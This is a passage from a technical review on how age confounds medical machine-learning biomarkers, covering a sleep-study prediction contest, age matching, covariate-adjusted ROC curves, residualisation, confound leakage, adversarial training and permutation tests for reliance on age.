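The table cannot show exactly how much the recordings add to age, because none of the four papers reports the AUROC of age alone on the second-phase validation set. The earlier formula for combining independent signals gives a rough estimate. An AUROC of 0.835 corresponds to a standardised difference of 1.38, and an age-conditioned AUROC of 0.736 to one of 0.89. If the entry from Cha and colleagues combined age with its other inputs in the best possible way, age alone would give a standardised difference of √(1.38² − 0.89²) = 1.05, or an AUROC of about 0.77. The other inputs would then add about 0.06,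 some of which may come from sex, race and body mass index rather than the recordings.

### Is there a signal beyond age?

Several teams' results on the training data suggest that the recorded signals help predict the diagnosis among patients of the same age. When Cha and colleagues trained on two institutions and tested on the third, their age-conditioned AUROC averaged 0.694, with a low of 0.654. Saini and colleagues reached 0.670 in cross-validation on a smaller set of patients. Retraining without the EEG lowered this to 0.551, while leaving out any other type of signal made much less difference.

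Zhou, Xie and colleagues, in *Integrating Sleep Foundation Model Representations and Digital Biomarkers*, found that a single measure, which is fairly easy to interpret, tended to be higher in patients than in controls. An automatic program had assigned each 30 seconds of sleep a probability of belonging to each of five stages. The researchers calculated how often these probabilities left the stage very uncertain around a change of stage. The patient had the higher value in 63.2% of 20,390 pairs of a patient and a control within two years of each other in age. The measure was higher in patients at all three training institutions, and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, body mass index and institution.

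This is better evidence than a high score from a large model, because age can explain little of the result. In such pairs, exact age would score only slightly above 50%, and an indirect sign of age would score even lower. But a sleep disorder, a drug or a poor recording could also make the program's output uncertain, so the result does not show that the measure reflects damage to the brain.

The same team's complete system reached only 0.626 on the validation set. *Rank Inversion in PSG Model Selection under Leave-One-Site-Out Evaluation*, by Nagaputra, Sheng and colleagues, describes three submitted systems that scored between 0.563 and 0.647. The one that had done best on the training institutions scored lowest. The signal beyond age therefore seems real but hard to extract reliably, and scores close to 0.75 were not typical.

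### Other shortcuts among people of the same age

The highest of these scores, 0.748, is also the hardest to interpret. Xu's program trained several models in turn and returned the most recent one if it ran out of time. The organisers did not send back the trained model, so Xu does not know which version produced that score. The complete version also used the time when each record was created in the database. Xu warns that this may encode when or how an institution collected its data, and recommends a separate test without it.

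In the contest, a control needs at least six years of follow-up, while a patient can receive the first diagnosis after one year. Someone whose sleep study took place four years before the data were extracted can therefore be a patient but not a control. If the creation time roughly follows the date of the study, a model could recognise some patients from it without any information about their sleep. PhysioNet randomly shifted the dates of studies and diagnoses by up to a year, which would weaken this cue but not remove it. Comparing people of the same age would not remove it either, because two 70-year-olds can have had their studies ten years apart.

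The follow-up rule could also make the controls unusually healthy. It excludes a person who died four years after the sleep study without a diagnosis, but keeps one who received two diagnoses in the second year and died in the fourth. At any age, the patients may therefore include more people with heart disease or other serious illnesses than the controls. A model that detected poor general health could then score above 0.5 without detecting anything specific to the brain. Saini and colleagues raise the related problem that the rule favours people with steady access to health care.

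Body mass index may also contribute. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled it between patients, their system's age-conditioned AUROC fell by 0.018, almost as much as when they shuffled age (0.019). Sex, education and institution could have similar effects. Matching pairs on these traits too would rule them out as explanations, but each added requirement leaves fewer pairs.

### Matching

The age-conditioned AUROC selects pairs when the results are already in. In matching, researchers instead choose a set of patients and controls who resemble one another, either when they recruit them or before they test the model. To match an existing test set by age and sex, a team can proceed as follows:

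1. Choose the largest acceptable age difference, such as two years, before looking at the model's scores.
2. For each patient, list the unused controls of the same sex within that difference, and choose the closest in age or pick one at random.
3. Leave out patients who have no suitable control, and controls whom no patient needs.
4. Run the demographic baseline on the matched set. Its AUROC should be close to 0.5.
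5. Calculate the AUROC of the biomarker on the same people.

The fourth step would have exposed the hidden age gap in the Swedish COPD recordings.

Matching can discard many people. In the worked example, with equal numbers of patients and controls, only about 62% of patients can have a control of the same age. The losses are greatest among the oldest. At age 76 there are 2.7 times as many patients as controls, so only 37% of patients that age have a match, and at 84 only 14% do. The matched result therefore describes a younger group of patients than the test is meant for. Recruiting ten controls for every patient would raise the share of patients with a match to about 99%.

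Matching patients and controls by age is impossible in some datasets. In the CAP Sleep Database, the youngest patient with REM sleep behaviour disorder is 16 years older than the oldest healthy control. No statistical method can separate the effect of the disease from that of age in this comparison without assuming how sleep changes over those 16 years.

Researchers still have to account for age in the analysis after matching, as Janes and Pepe showed in *Matching in studies of classification accuracy* (2008). Suppose a score is the sum of two independent parts, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. One part depends only on age, and the other responds to the disease and is 0.5 higher on average in patients. If researchers compare each patient only with a control of the same age, the age part cancels out, and the AUROC is Φ(0.5/√2) = 0.64. If they compare every patient in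 the matched set with every control, most pairs differ in age. The age part no longer favours the patients, but it adds noise, which lowers the AUROC to Φ(0.5/2) = 0.60.

Janes and Pepe also point out that matching makes it much harder to measure a biomarker's incremental value. Matching on age brings the AUROC of age to about 0.5, so researchers cannot use the matched data to estimate how well age predicts the disease in the clinic, or how much the biomarker would add to that prediction.

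### COVID-19 recordings and hip X-rays

Matching has greatly reduced the apparent accuracy of some models. During the pandemic, several groups reported that networks could detect COVID-19 from the sound of a cough or a voice. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening over simple symptoms checkers*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on 67,842 people in Britain, 23,514 of whom had a positive PCR test. Their classifier had an AUROC of 0.846 (95% interval 0.838 to 0.854), which fell to 0.619 (0.594 to 0.644) in a test set matched on traits that included symptoms.

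How people entered the study explains much of the difference. Infected participants were much more likely to have symptoms than uninfected ones, so a network that recognised people with a cough could usually predict the test result. Reported symptoms predicted infection better than the recordings did.

Unlike age, symptoms are caused by the infection, so matching on them removes an effect of the disease as well as a recruitment bias. The 0.619 therefore measures how well the sound distinguishes infected from uninfected people with similar symptoms. This is the right measure for someone who can simply ask whether a person has a cough, but it can't support a claim that infection has no effect on the voice.

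In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) separated patient traits from how the hospital had handled the scan. They trained networks on 17,587 X-rays and tested the fracture model on three sets of images.

| Test set | AUROC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.78 |
| Balanced by patient traits | 0.67 |
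| Balanced by patient traits and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The hospital variables included the scanner model, which a network could identify from the image almost perfectly, and whether the doctor had marked the request as a priority. Balancing only patient traits would have left an AUROC of 0.67, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that the model had learned to detect fractures. Balancing the hospital variables too made the AUROC indistinguishable from chance, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.58.

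Radiologists diagnose hip fractures from X-rays, so the images contain signs of the fracture that this network had not learned to use. A low matched AUROC is therefore evidence about one particular model, and another model trained on the same kind of scan may do better.

### Covariate-adjusted ROC curves

Matching by age discards people, and comparing only within a two-year age band leaves out most pairs. The covariate-adjusted ROC curve can use everyone's data. Janes and Pepe described it in *Adjusting for covariate effects on classification accuracy using the covariate-adjusted receiver operating characteristic curve* (2009). A covariate is any trait the analysis takes into account, such as age. The method measures how unusual each patient's score would be among disease-free people of the same age.

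Researchers estimate how scores are distributed among the controls at each age, for example with a regression of score on age. For each patient, they then calculate the share of controls of the same age who would score lower. The age-adjusted AUROC is the average of these shares over all patients.

For example, the noisy copy of age gives controls aged 76 an average score of 76 with a standard deviation of 6, so a 76-year-old patient who scores 80 is above Φ(4/6), or 75%, of them. A 64-year-old patient who scores 70 is above Φ(6/6), or 84%, of controls aged 64. The younger patient's score is lower but more unusual for their age. Over many patients, the shares for this model would be spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5, because its errors are unrelated to disease.

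Like an ordinary ROC curve, the full curve plots the share of patients detected against the rate of false alarms, but the cut-off varies with age so that the rate of false alarms is the same at every age. To allow false alarms in 10% of controls, researchers would set the cut-off for the noisy copy at about 72 for 64-year-olds and 84 for 76-year-olds.

The adjusted AUROC weights every patient equally, but the contest's metric weights every pair equally, so a patient with 40 controls of a similar age counts 40 times as much in the contest as a patient with one. If a model works better at some ages than at others, the two methods can produce different results even with a very large sample.

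The regression uses more of the data, but its assumed relationship between age and score has to be right. If scores rise steeply after 75 and the regression assumes a straight line, many older people will appear to have unusually high scores for their age. Since more of the patients than the controls are old, the adjusted AUROC will be too high. If the oldest control is 75, the regression also has to extrapolate to produce a figure for an 85-year-old patient. A narrow age band avoids this by excluding the patient.

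### How uncertain same-age results are

A large number of pairs can make a result look more precise than it is. The 20,390 pairs in the analysis by Zhou and colleagues come from training data with at most 498 positive patients, so each positive patient appears in about 41 or more pairs on average. Pairs that share a patient are not independent, so the number of patients limits the precision.

The covariate-adjusted approach gives a rough size for the error. If a score is useless, the patients' shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.29. With 100 patients and unlimited controls, their average has a standard error of 0.29/√100, or about 0.03, so a useless score could easily reach 0.55. With 25 patients, the standard error would be 0.06, and a useless score could reach 0.60. Small numbers also explain the wide interval around the same-age result in the COPD analysis.

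Nobody outside the sleep contest's organising team can calculate a confidence interval. Nagaputra and colleagues note that this would require the predictions for each validation patient, which teams did not receive. The gap between 0.554 and 0.748 is unlikely to be due to chance if the validation set has at least 100 patients with a later diagnosis. The order of the three highest scores in the table is much less certain. Teams also chose which entries to report after seeing their validation scores, so the best reported scores are somewhat too high.

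A bootstrap can produce a confidence interval when the predictions are available. Each round has to resample people rather than pairs, then form the same-age pairs again from that sample.

### Same-age results and the clinic's mix of ages

A clinic may have to decide whether a 60-year-old or an 80-year-old should have the next appointment for memory tests. The age-conditioned AUROC doesn't measure how well a score makes that choice. A score with an age-conditioned AUROC of 0.64 could have an ordinary AUROC of 0.64 if it is unrelated to age within each group, or 0.785 if it combines the same signal with age as in the earlier example. The second score would be much more useful for deciding whom to test first.

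Equal performance at every age does not mean equal usefulness either. Suppose a biomarker has an age-adjusted AUROC of 0.74 at all ages, and a clinic sets its cut-offs so that 10% of healthy people of each age get a false alarm. It would then detect about 35% of patients. If 1% of 50-year-olds and 20% of 80-year-olds will develop the disease, the results per 1,000 people tested are as follows:

| Age | Patients detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
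|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 or 4 | 99 | 3% |
| 80 | 70 | 80 | 47% |

An alarm would justify further tests in an 80-year-old but would nearly always be false in a 50-year-old. To estimate a person's actual risk, the clinic has to add age back into the calculation, using a regression fitted to people who resemble its patients.

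## Removing age from the data

Comparing people of the same age deals with age after a model has produced its scores. Developers can also try to remove age beforehand, so that the model cannot learn from it. The usual method is residualisation, which subtracts from each feature the part that a regression on age predicts. For a feature x, such as minutes of deep sleep, it works as follows:

1. Fit a straight line, x = αa + β, where a is age, to people in the training data.
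2. Calculate σ, the standard deviation of people's distances from the line.
3. Replace each person's x with the residual, r = (x − αa − β)/σ.
4. Train the classifier on the residuals, without age.
5. Use the same α, β and σ for the test patients.

Suppose healthy people average 120 minutes of deep sleep minus one minute per year of age, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. An 80-year-old who gets 50 minutes is 10 minutes above the expected 40, which gives a standardized residual of 0.5. A 60-year-old who also gets 50 minutes is 10 minutes below the expected 60, which gives a standardized residual of −0.5.

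### Controls only or everyone

Dukart, Schroeter and Mueller (2011), in *Age Correction in Dementia*, fitted the line only to healthy controls in order to subtract normal ageing. They warned that a line fitted to patients might also remove changes caused by the disease.

Fitting the age correction to everyone, instead of only to controls, can remove part of the disease's effect. In the earlier worked example, patients average 72 years and controls 64, with a standard deviation of 8 in each group. Suppose the disease also reduces deep sleep by 20 minutes. Patients then average 28 minutes less than controls, 8 because they are older and 20 because they are ill. A line fitted to controls falls by 1 minute per year of age, so correcting with it removes the 8 minutes and leaves the 20. If the groups are equally large, a line fitted to everyone falls by 1.5 minutes per year, because the older people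 in the sample are more often patients, who also lose sleep to the disease. Correcting with that line removes 12 minutes and leaves 16.

Ranking people by how little deep sleep they get gives an AUROC of 0.82 before age correction, 0.76 after the correction fitted only to controls, and 0.71 after the correction fitted to everyone. The line fitted to everyone is steeper and introduces a false trend, in which an 80-year-old's corrected deep sleep is 10 minutes higher than that of a 60-year-old in the same condition.

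Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization*, proved the general rule. Fitting to everyone multiplies the covariance between feature and disease by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between age and diagnosis. In the example, ρ² is 0.2, which is why 20 minutes shrink to 16. Chaibub Neto's alternative is to include the diagnosis in the regression,

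x = αa + γy + β,

where y is 1 for patients and 0 for controls, and then to subtract only αa. Developers need diagnoses to estimate α in the training data, but not to correct a new patient. The method uses more people than a controls-only fit, which helps in small studies, but it assumes that ageing changes the feature at the same rate in patients and controls.

### Inside the training fold or on all the data

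If a team fits the line to all its data before cross-validation, the test patients influence the features the model trains on. The procedure also can't be repeated in a clinic, where new patients arrive after the model is finished.

Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022), in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, found that fitting the correction for a confound such as age to the training and test data together can distort results in either direction. In a simulation where brain data did predict the outcome, this joint fit removed the signal completely. When they used brain scans of people aged 18 to 88 to predict fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which falls with age), the joint fit barely changed the accuracy, although most of it seems to have come from age. The average error was 4.10 points without correction and 4.08 with the joint fit.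 When they fitted the correction to the training data only, the error rose to 5.59, which was not significantly better than chance.

*Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* compared the two procedures in models that predict sex from brain scans and also found that fitting inside the training folds gave a better estimate of performance on new data.

If the age-correction line is fitted only to controls, their residuals will be slightly too small, because least squares puts the line as close as possible to the people it is fitted to. If the same controls are then used for testing, a classifier can identify them by their small residuals. To check for this, Dukart and colleagues split their controls into two halves and corrected each half with the line fitted to the other. Correcting for age still improved accuracy, from 82.4% to 84.3%.

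### A straight line or a curve

Subtracting a straight-line fit on age from a feature removes only the linear part of its relationship with age. If deep sleep falls quickly until 60 and then levels off, the residuals will be too high in the young and the old and too low in between. A flexible classifier can combine such residuals from many features to estimate age. Outside medicine, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) subtracted nuisance traits such as length from a model's scores in thirteen tasks, then tested whether the traits could still be predicted from what remained. Linear models could no longer predict them, but a nonlinear model could in seven tasks, though only weakly.

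A curve can fit the effect of age better than a straight line, but Chyzhyk and colleagues warn that a very flexible curve also fits chance variation and may remove part of the signal of interest. Dukart and colleagues chose a line because an earlier study of 465 healthy people had found no significant nonlinear relationship between grey matter and age. Developers can check their choice by plotting residuals against age for controls left out of the fit. The residuals should show no pattern.

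The shape of the age effect matters most when the groups being compared hardly overlap in age. *A confounder controlled machine learning approach* (Hassanzadeh, Abrol and colleagues, 2024) used brain scans to distinguish people with schizophrenia from people with Alzheimer's disease or late mild cognitive impairment. The scans came from two studies, whose participants averaged 36 and 77 years old. Accuracy fell from 98.5% to 85.2% after the researchers regressed out age and sex and adjusted for scanning site. The remaining accuracy may reflect the diseases, but it could also partly reflect nonlinear effects of age that a linear adjustment doesn't remove.

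### Two teams in the sleep contest

Two teams in the PhysioNet contest tried residualisation and got opposite results on the age-conditioned AUROC, which compares only people whose ages differ by no more than two years.

Cha and colleagues, from the Korean company NLICA, set the age column to zero and subtracted age trends from the other 272 numerical features. In each fold, they fitted the trends to people without a later diagnosis. In *Age-Residualized Physiological Biomarkers and Gradient-Boosted Trees for Predicting Cognitive Impairment from Polysomnography*, Fischer, Boehi and colleagues at the University of Basel started with 136 sleep measures that did not include age. They calculated age residuals for 23 of these and added them to the original 136. They also introduced bagging, averaging 15 models trained on different parts of the data.

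The table includes the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is higher when more of the top-scoring people are true cases.

| Entry | Age-conditioned AUROC | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cha and colleagues, original | 0.720 | 0.836 | 0.322 |
| Cha and colleagues, age removed | 0.736 | 0.835 | 0.302 |
| Fischer and colleagues, original | 0.685 | 0.764 | 0.212 |
| Fischer and colleagues, residuals and bagging added | 0.669 | 0.802 | 0.297 |

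The Korean team's result is what one would hope for, but the 0.10 gap between its ordinary and age-conditioned AUROCs suggests that the final score still carries a good deal of information about age. One likely reason is that half of the score came from a network applied directly to the EEG, which the team did not correct for age.

The corrected features may also have contributed. Among the people used to fit the trends, the typical feature's rank correlation with age fell from about 0.08 to 0.015. But the 10% of features most correlated with age still had correlations of at least 0.09 to 0.12, depending on the fold. Cha and colleagues say that their results do not show the system to be independent of age.

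### How a residual can reveal age

In the Basel entry, adding residuals may have given the model exact age, which it did not have before. Rearranging the formula for the residual gives

σr = x − αa − β

a = (x − β − σr)/α,

as long as α is not zero. Anyone who has both the raw feature and its residual can therefore calculate the person's age. In the deep-sleep example, α is −1, β is 120 and σ is 20. A person with 50 minutes of deep sleep and a residual of 0.5 must be (50 − 120 − 10)/(−1) = 80 years old.

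The Basel model had 23 such pairs. Its decision trees usually split on one feature at a time, so they could not apply the formula directly, but a series of splits on x and r can approximate it. The team also chose the model's settings by ordinary AUROC, which a model can raise by using age. A model that gained access to age should improve on ordinary AUROC and AUPRC but not among people of the same age, and the table shows this pattern.

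Fischer and colleagues did not test this explanation, and bagging may account for some or all of the change. They could separate the effects of age and bagging by entering a bagged model with the raw features and an age column but no residuals. If age is the reason, this model should score about the same as the final entry. Replacing the 23 raw features with their residuals, instead of keeping both, would remove the exact formula for age.

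Neither comparison is strong evidence for or against residualisation. The age-conditioned AUROC rose by 0.016 in one comparison and fell by the same amount in the other, and each change comes from a single pair of entries at one hospital. Fischer and colleagues calculated a 95% interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.84 for the age-conditioned AUROC on a test set of their own, which they considered comparable in size. The difference between two entries scored on the same patients can be estimated more precisely, but a change of 0.016 could still easily be due to chance.

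### Confound leakage

Residualisation can also put information about age or another confounder into features that did not contain it. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) named this problem in *Confound-leakage* and showed that it can make a useless model look accurate. Unlike ordinary data leakage, it can occur even when the test patients are kept separate from the training patients.

The simplest case is a yes-or-no feature and a yes-or-no confounder. Suppose 30% of people with depression and 28% of people without it have some feature of speech, coded as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Regressing out depression subtracts each group's average. People with depression then have values of 0.70 or −0.30, and the others have 0.72 or −0.28. The original feature barely predicted depression, but the adjusted values show exactly who has it. A decision tree can exploit differences this small, whereas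 a linear model hardly can.

Something similar can happen with age. If most people have no leg movements during sleep, their raw values are zero. After the subtraction, those people's values depend only on age, so they are ranked exactly by age. Cha and colleagues list this as a weakness of their method, because they applied the same subtraction to features with only a few possible values.

Continuous features can also leak if they are skewed. Hamdan and colleagues studied speech recordings from 126 people with and without ADHD. A random forest using 6,016 speech features had an AUROC of 0.71. When they regressed out age, sex, education and a depression score, the AUROC rose to 0.86. Removing a confounder can legitimately improve a model by removing noise. They therefore repeated the analysis after shuffling each feature among the participants, which destroys any real information in it. With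 the depression score regressed out, a model using the shuffled features still had an AUROC of 0.84.

Fitting the regression only to healthy people did not solve the problem. The AUROC of the shuffled features still rose from 0.51 to 0.79.

To check for leakage, developers can shuffle the features while leaving each person's age and diagnosis in place, residualise as usual, and then train and test the model. Shuffling the diagnoses instead would miss the leak because it would also break the link between age and diagnosis. An AUROC clearly above 0.5 indicates leakage. A result near 0.5 is reassuring but not conclusive, since Hamdan and colleagues constructed an example of leakage that the check did not detect. They found no leakage with linear classifiers, so developers can also compare a random forest with a logistic regression on the same residuals.

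Later studies have found the same problem elsewhere. Kuhles, Hamdan and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, used speech to predict how quickly 231 healthy adults completed the two parts of a trail-making test. Regressing out age, sex and education should have made the task harder, but predictions improved. For the first part, the model explained 26% of the variation in times, but models with shuffled features did at least as well in about a fifth of 1,000 repetitions. For the second part, it explained 21%, and shuffled features rarely matched that (p = 0.017), so the speech probably did contain some information about performance.

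*When Residualization Helps an Audit* (2026) found a similar effect in language-model data, where linear subtraction raised a random forest's success at recovering the removed variable from 0.581 to 0.827. It proposes dividing the data into about 20 narrow bands of the confounder and replacing each value with its rank within the band, breaking ties at random. For age, this would mean recording that a person has more deep sleep than 30% of people of about the same age. In a large enough sample, these ranks contain no information about which band a person is in. The reference group has to come from the training data, because ranking within the test data leaked information again.

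### Adversarial training

A network that works directly on images learns its own features during training, so developers have no fixed list of measurements to residualise. In adversarial training, they add a second network, the adversary, which tries to predict age from the first network's internal features. The first network learns to minimise

diagnosis error − λ × age-prediction error,

so it gains by making the adversary fail. A larger λ puts more weight on hiding age. Erasure, by contrast, removes age from the features of a model that has already been trained.

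In *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020) used this method to detect HIV infection from brain scans of 122 patients, whose average age was 51, and 223 controls, whose average age was 45. They trained the adversary only on controls because HIV may speed up brain ageing and they wanted to keep that effect.

To test whether the final features still contained information about age, they trained a new model to predict age from them. Its predictions for controls correlated with true age at 0.95 using features from an ordinary network, and at 0.12 using features from the adversarial one. In a subset with similar ages in both groups, the adversarial network raised balanced accuracy from 68.4% to 74.2% and detected 63% of the younger patients, compared with 36% for the ordinary network.

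The method does not always work this well. *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* (Yata, Jena and colleagues, 2026) applied it to data from 768 women. The adversary still placed 62% of test patients in the correct one of three age groups, compared with 47% for always choosing the largest group. The effect on differences in detection between age groups also varied greatly across splits of the data.

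### Does removing age remove the disease?

Alzheimer's disease and normal ageing both shrink the brain, often in the same regions. Dukart and colleagues cite a study in which a model trained to estimate age from brain scans overestimated the age of patients with mild Alzheimer's by about ten years. One objection to residualisation is therefore that it over-adjusts, because removing age from the data will also remove signs of any disease that changes the body as ageing does.

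A correction fitted to healthy controls largely avoids this, because it subtracts only what is normal for a person's actual age and leaves any further change that resembles ageing. If a 70-year-old patient has as little deep sleep as a healthy 80-year-old, the correction subtracts the loss expected by age 70 and leaves the extra ten minutes. In Dukart and colleagues' study, the correction raised accuracy at detecting Alzheimer's from 83% to 85%, even though patients and controls had the same average age. Without it, the model tended to miss younger patients and misclassify older controls.

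Age adjustment subtracts the same amount from a feature for any two people of exactly the same age, so the difference between them does not change, even if the fitted line is wrong. Over-adjusting a single feature can therefore affect only comparisons between people of different ages.

The objection is correct when the line is fitted to everyone, as the loss of 4 of the 20 minutes showed. The loss can be much larger when the confounder and the outcome are closely related. Chyzhyk and colleagues predicted age from the brain scans of 9,302 people after regressing out head movement, which also varies with age. The average error was 8.2 years, worse than the 7.1 years they got by training on shuffled ages. When they left the scans uncorrected and tested the model on people chosen so that movement and age were nearly unrelated, the error was 5.1 years, so the correction had removed a signal that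 did not come from head movement.

A controls-only fit can also over-adjust if some older controls have early, undiagnosed disease, because the regression then treats part of the disease's effect as normal ageing.

A disease may also look different at different ages, and subtracting an average age trend cannot correct for that. Griffin, Gohil and colleagues (2026), in *The role of age in the relationship between brain structure and cognition*, removed age from the brain measurements and cognitive scores of 25,170 people in the UK Biobank. Models trained on the younger half still predicted cognition in the older half, but models trained on the older half failed to predict it in the younger half. A biomarker developed mainly on older patients could therefore fail in younger ones even after residualisation.

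The objection is strongest when ageing is part of how the disease develops. Suppose everyone loses some nerve cells each year, and dementia begins once a person has lost a certain number. An average 80-year-old is then closer to dementia than an average 60-year-old, but both have a residual of zero. The residual can help test whether a scan reveals more than age does, but on its own it predicts dementia poorly.

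Developers can give the model age as a separate input. Since x = αa + β + σr, the original feature x can be recovered from age a and the residual r, so no information is lost. *Differential dementia detection from multimodal brain images in a real‐world dataset* uses a similar design, in which adversarial training obscures age in the features taken from brain scans and the model receives the patient's age separately.

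## Testing whether a model's score relies on age

Age correction can fail without anyone noticing, so developers also need to test the finished model. Some tests require only each person's score, age and diagnosis, so an outside reviewer can run them. Others require retraining the model or access to its internal features.

### Checks that need only the scores

In *Heterogeneous digital biomarker integration out-performs patient self-reports in predicting Parkinson's disease*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2022) trained networks on data from mPower, a research app that asks people to tap their phone's screen, walk and say "ah". Their best single tapping model had an AUROC of 0.935. But 3,753 of the 5,324 people without Parkinson's who gave their age were 35 or younger, compared with 36 of the 1,055 people with it. Ranking participants by the paper's four age bands alone gives an AUROC of 0.91.

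The networks' scores rose with age, which Deng and colleagues attribute to the larger number of patients among older people. A reviewer can test this explanation by calculating the rank correlation between score and age in disease-free people only, since patients cannot cause a rise in that group. Subtracting the AUROC on age-matched pairs from the AUROC on everyone shows how much of the result depends on age differences. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) recommends both checks for people who have no access to a model's features.

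The table applies them to three scores from the earlier worked examples, in which patients are on average one standard deviation older than controls.

| Score | Correlation with age in controls | AUROC, everyone | AUROC, same age | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy copy of age | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Disease sign unrelated to age | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Age combined with that sign | 0.89 | 0.785 | 0.64 | 0.15 |

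The correlation between score and age has to exclude patients, because they are older and score higher. With equal numbers of patients and controls, these differences alone give the disease sign in the second row a correlation of about 0.11 with age across everyone. The third row shows that a strong correlation with age does not rule out a real signal, so the same-age AUROC should be reported along with the drop.

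In Deng and colleagues' study, the AUROC stayed above 0.85 within each age group over 35. This suggests that the phone recordings contain some information about Parkinson's, although age can still help predict the diagnosis within a 15-year band.

Sharma applied both checks to RETFound, a foundation model for photographs of the retina, using the public dataset PAPILA. The dataset has 87 photographs of eyes with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, and 333 of healthy eyes from generally younger people. Sharma first left RETFound unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its features, then trained part of RETFound itself three times, with different random seeds.

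| Version of RETFound | AUROC | Correlation with age in healthy eyes | Drop after age matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.826 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Further trained | 0.827 to 0.837 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.11 |

The extra training hardly changed the AUROC, but it nearly doubled the correlation with age. Judged by AUROC alone, the two versions would have seemed equally good. On ODIR-5K, a larger collection of 6,713 photographs with a smaller age gap, the same kind of training raised the AUROC from 0.827 to about 0.91 while the drop stayed at about 0.01, so the improvement there did not come from age.

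We cannot tell why a score correlates with age in healthy people from the correlation alone. In the earlier deep-sleep example, a score based on lack of deep sleep would correlate with age at about 0.37 among controls, but it would also respond to the disease. Some older controls may also have undiagnosed early disease.

### The partial confounder test

In a small control group, a correlation between score and age may be due to chance. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) proposed a significance test, the partial confounder test, that uses patients as well as controls. Its null hypothesis is that score and age are unrelated among people with the same diagnosis. Rejecting it means that the score depends on age in a way that the diagnosis does not explain.

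The test works as follows:

1. Estimate how age is distributed among people with each diagnosis.
2. Reassign the ages at random among the participants, while preserving the relationship between age and diagnosis.
3. Calculate how much of the variation in the scores the reassigned ages explain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of rounds in which the reassigned ages explain at least as much as the real ones.

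For a yes-or-no diagnosis, a simple version of the test would shuffle ages separately within the patient group and the control group. Patients would still be older than controls, but age would have no other link with the score.

Spisak's full confounder test has a different null hypothesis, that score and diagnosis are unrelated among people of the same age. Rejecting it means that age does not fully account for the model's success. With enough people, the noisy copy of age would fail the partial test but give no significant result on the full test. The disease sign unrelated to age would do the opposite, and the combination of the two would give a significant result on both. This is a good reason to run both tests, as the researchers did in *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?*

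Even small studies can detect heavy reliance on age. In Spisak's simulations, the partial test almost always detected a confounder that explained more than 25% of the variation in the scores, even with 50 people. Age explains 64% of the variation in the noisy copy. When the confounder explained about 12%, the test detected it in 75% to 98% of simulations with 100 people. A confounder that explained 4% took several hundred people to detect. A non-significant result from a small study is therefore weak evidence that a model's score does not rely on age.

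The test can also show whether a correction has worked. Spisak trained a model to recognise autism from the brain scans of 866 people and found that its predictions depended on the scanning centre. Two ways of correcting for the centre both raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.75, so the AUROC could not distinguish between them. The test detected no remaining dependence after a regression on centre (p = 1.0), but still detected some after ComBat, a method for making data from different scanners comparable (p = 0.009).

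The test does not require retraining the model or assuming a particular distribution for the scores. Simpler methods, such as a rank correlation adjusted for diagnosis, gave too many false positives in the simulations when relationships were curved.

A significant partial test does not prove that a model uses age as a shortcut. The test would also be significant for the amount of deep sleep, because ageing and disease both reduce it. A score that measures only disease severity could also give a significant result if older patients are more severely ill, because a yes-or-no diagnosis does not record severity.

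### Restricted permutation

A restricted permutation test has the same null hypothesis as the full confounder test, but it involves retraining the model. Researchers divide people into age bands and shuffle the diagnoses within each band, so each diagnosis stays with someone of similar age. They repeat the shuffle many times, each time training and testing the model on the shuffled diagnoses. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the AUROC is at least as high as with the real diagnoses.

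Suppose a study has 100 younger people, 20 of whom are ill, and 100 older people, 60 of whom are ill. A model that uses only the age band has an AUROC of 0.71. Shuffling the diagnoses within each band leaves 20 ill people in the younger band and 60 in the older one, so this model's AUROC remains 0.71. If another model scores 0.80 with the real diagnoses and about 0.71 with the shuffled ones, it must have learned something besides the age band.

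*Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (Chaibub Neto, 2018) compares models trained on real and shuffled labels in simulated data. When both the confounder and the disease affected the features, the AUROC was about 0.98 with real labels and about 0.9 with shuffled ones (p < 0.0001). When only the confounder affected the features, the AUROC was about 0.75 with either set of labels (p = 0.59).

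In *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2018) tested classifiers on 30-second walking recordings from mPower. They shuffled diagnoses within six groups defined by sex and three age bands. Two kinds of classifier had AUROCs above 0.81 with the real diagnoses and around 0.7 with the shuffled ones. The recordings therefore seemed to contain a sign of Parkinson's, but age and sex could account for much of the classifiers' performance.

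The choice of age bands affects this conclusion. When the team used only two bands, divided between ages 58 and 59, the shuffled AUROC was much lower than with three or four. Patients within such wide bands are still older than controls, and shuffling removes that difference too, so some of the effect of age is mistaken for an effect of disease. A fifth band made no further difference, so four seemed to be enough for these data.

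The team also used the rise in the shuffled AUROC from 0.5 to 0.7 to measure how much the model had learned about age and sex. From this they estimated that the AUROC without confounding would be about 0.66. A year later, *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues, 2019) showed that this measure is biased whenever the disease also changes the features.

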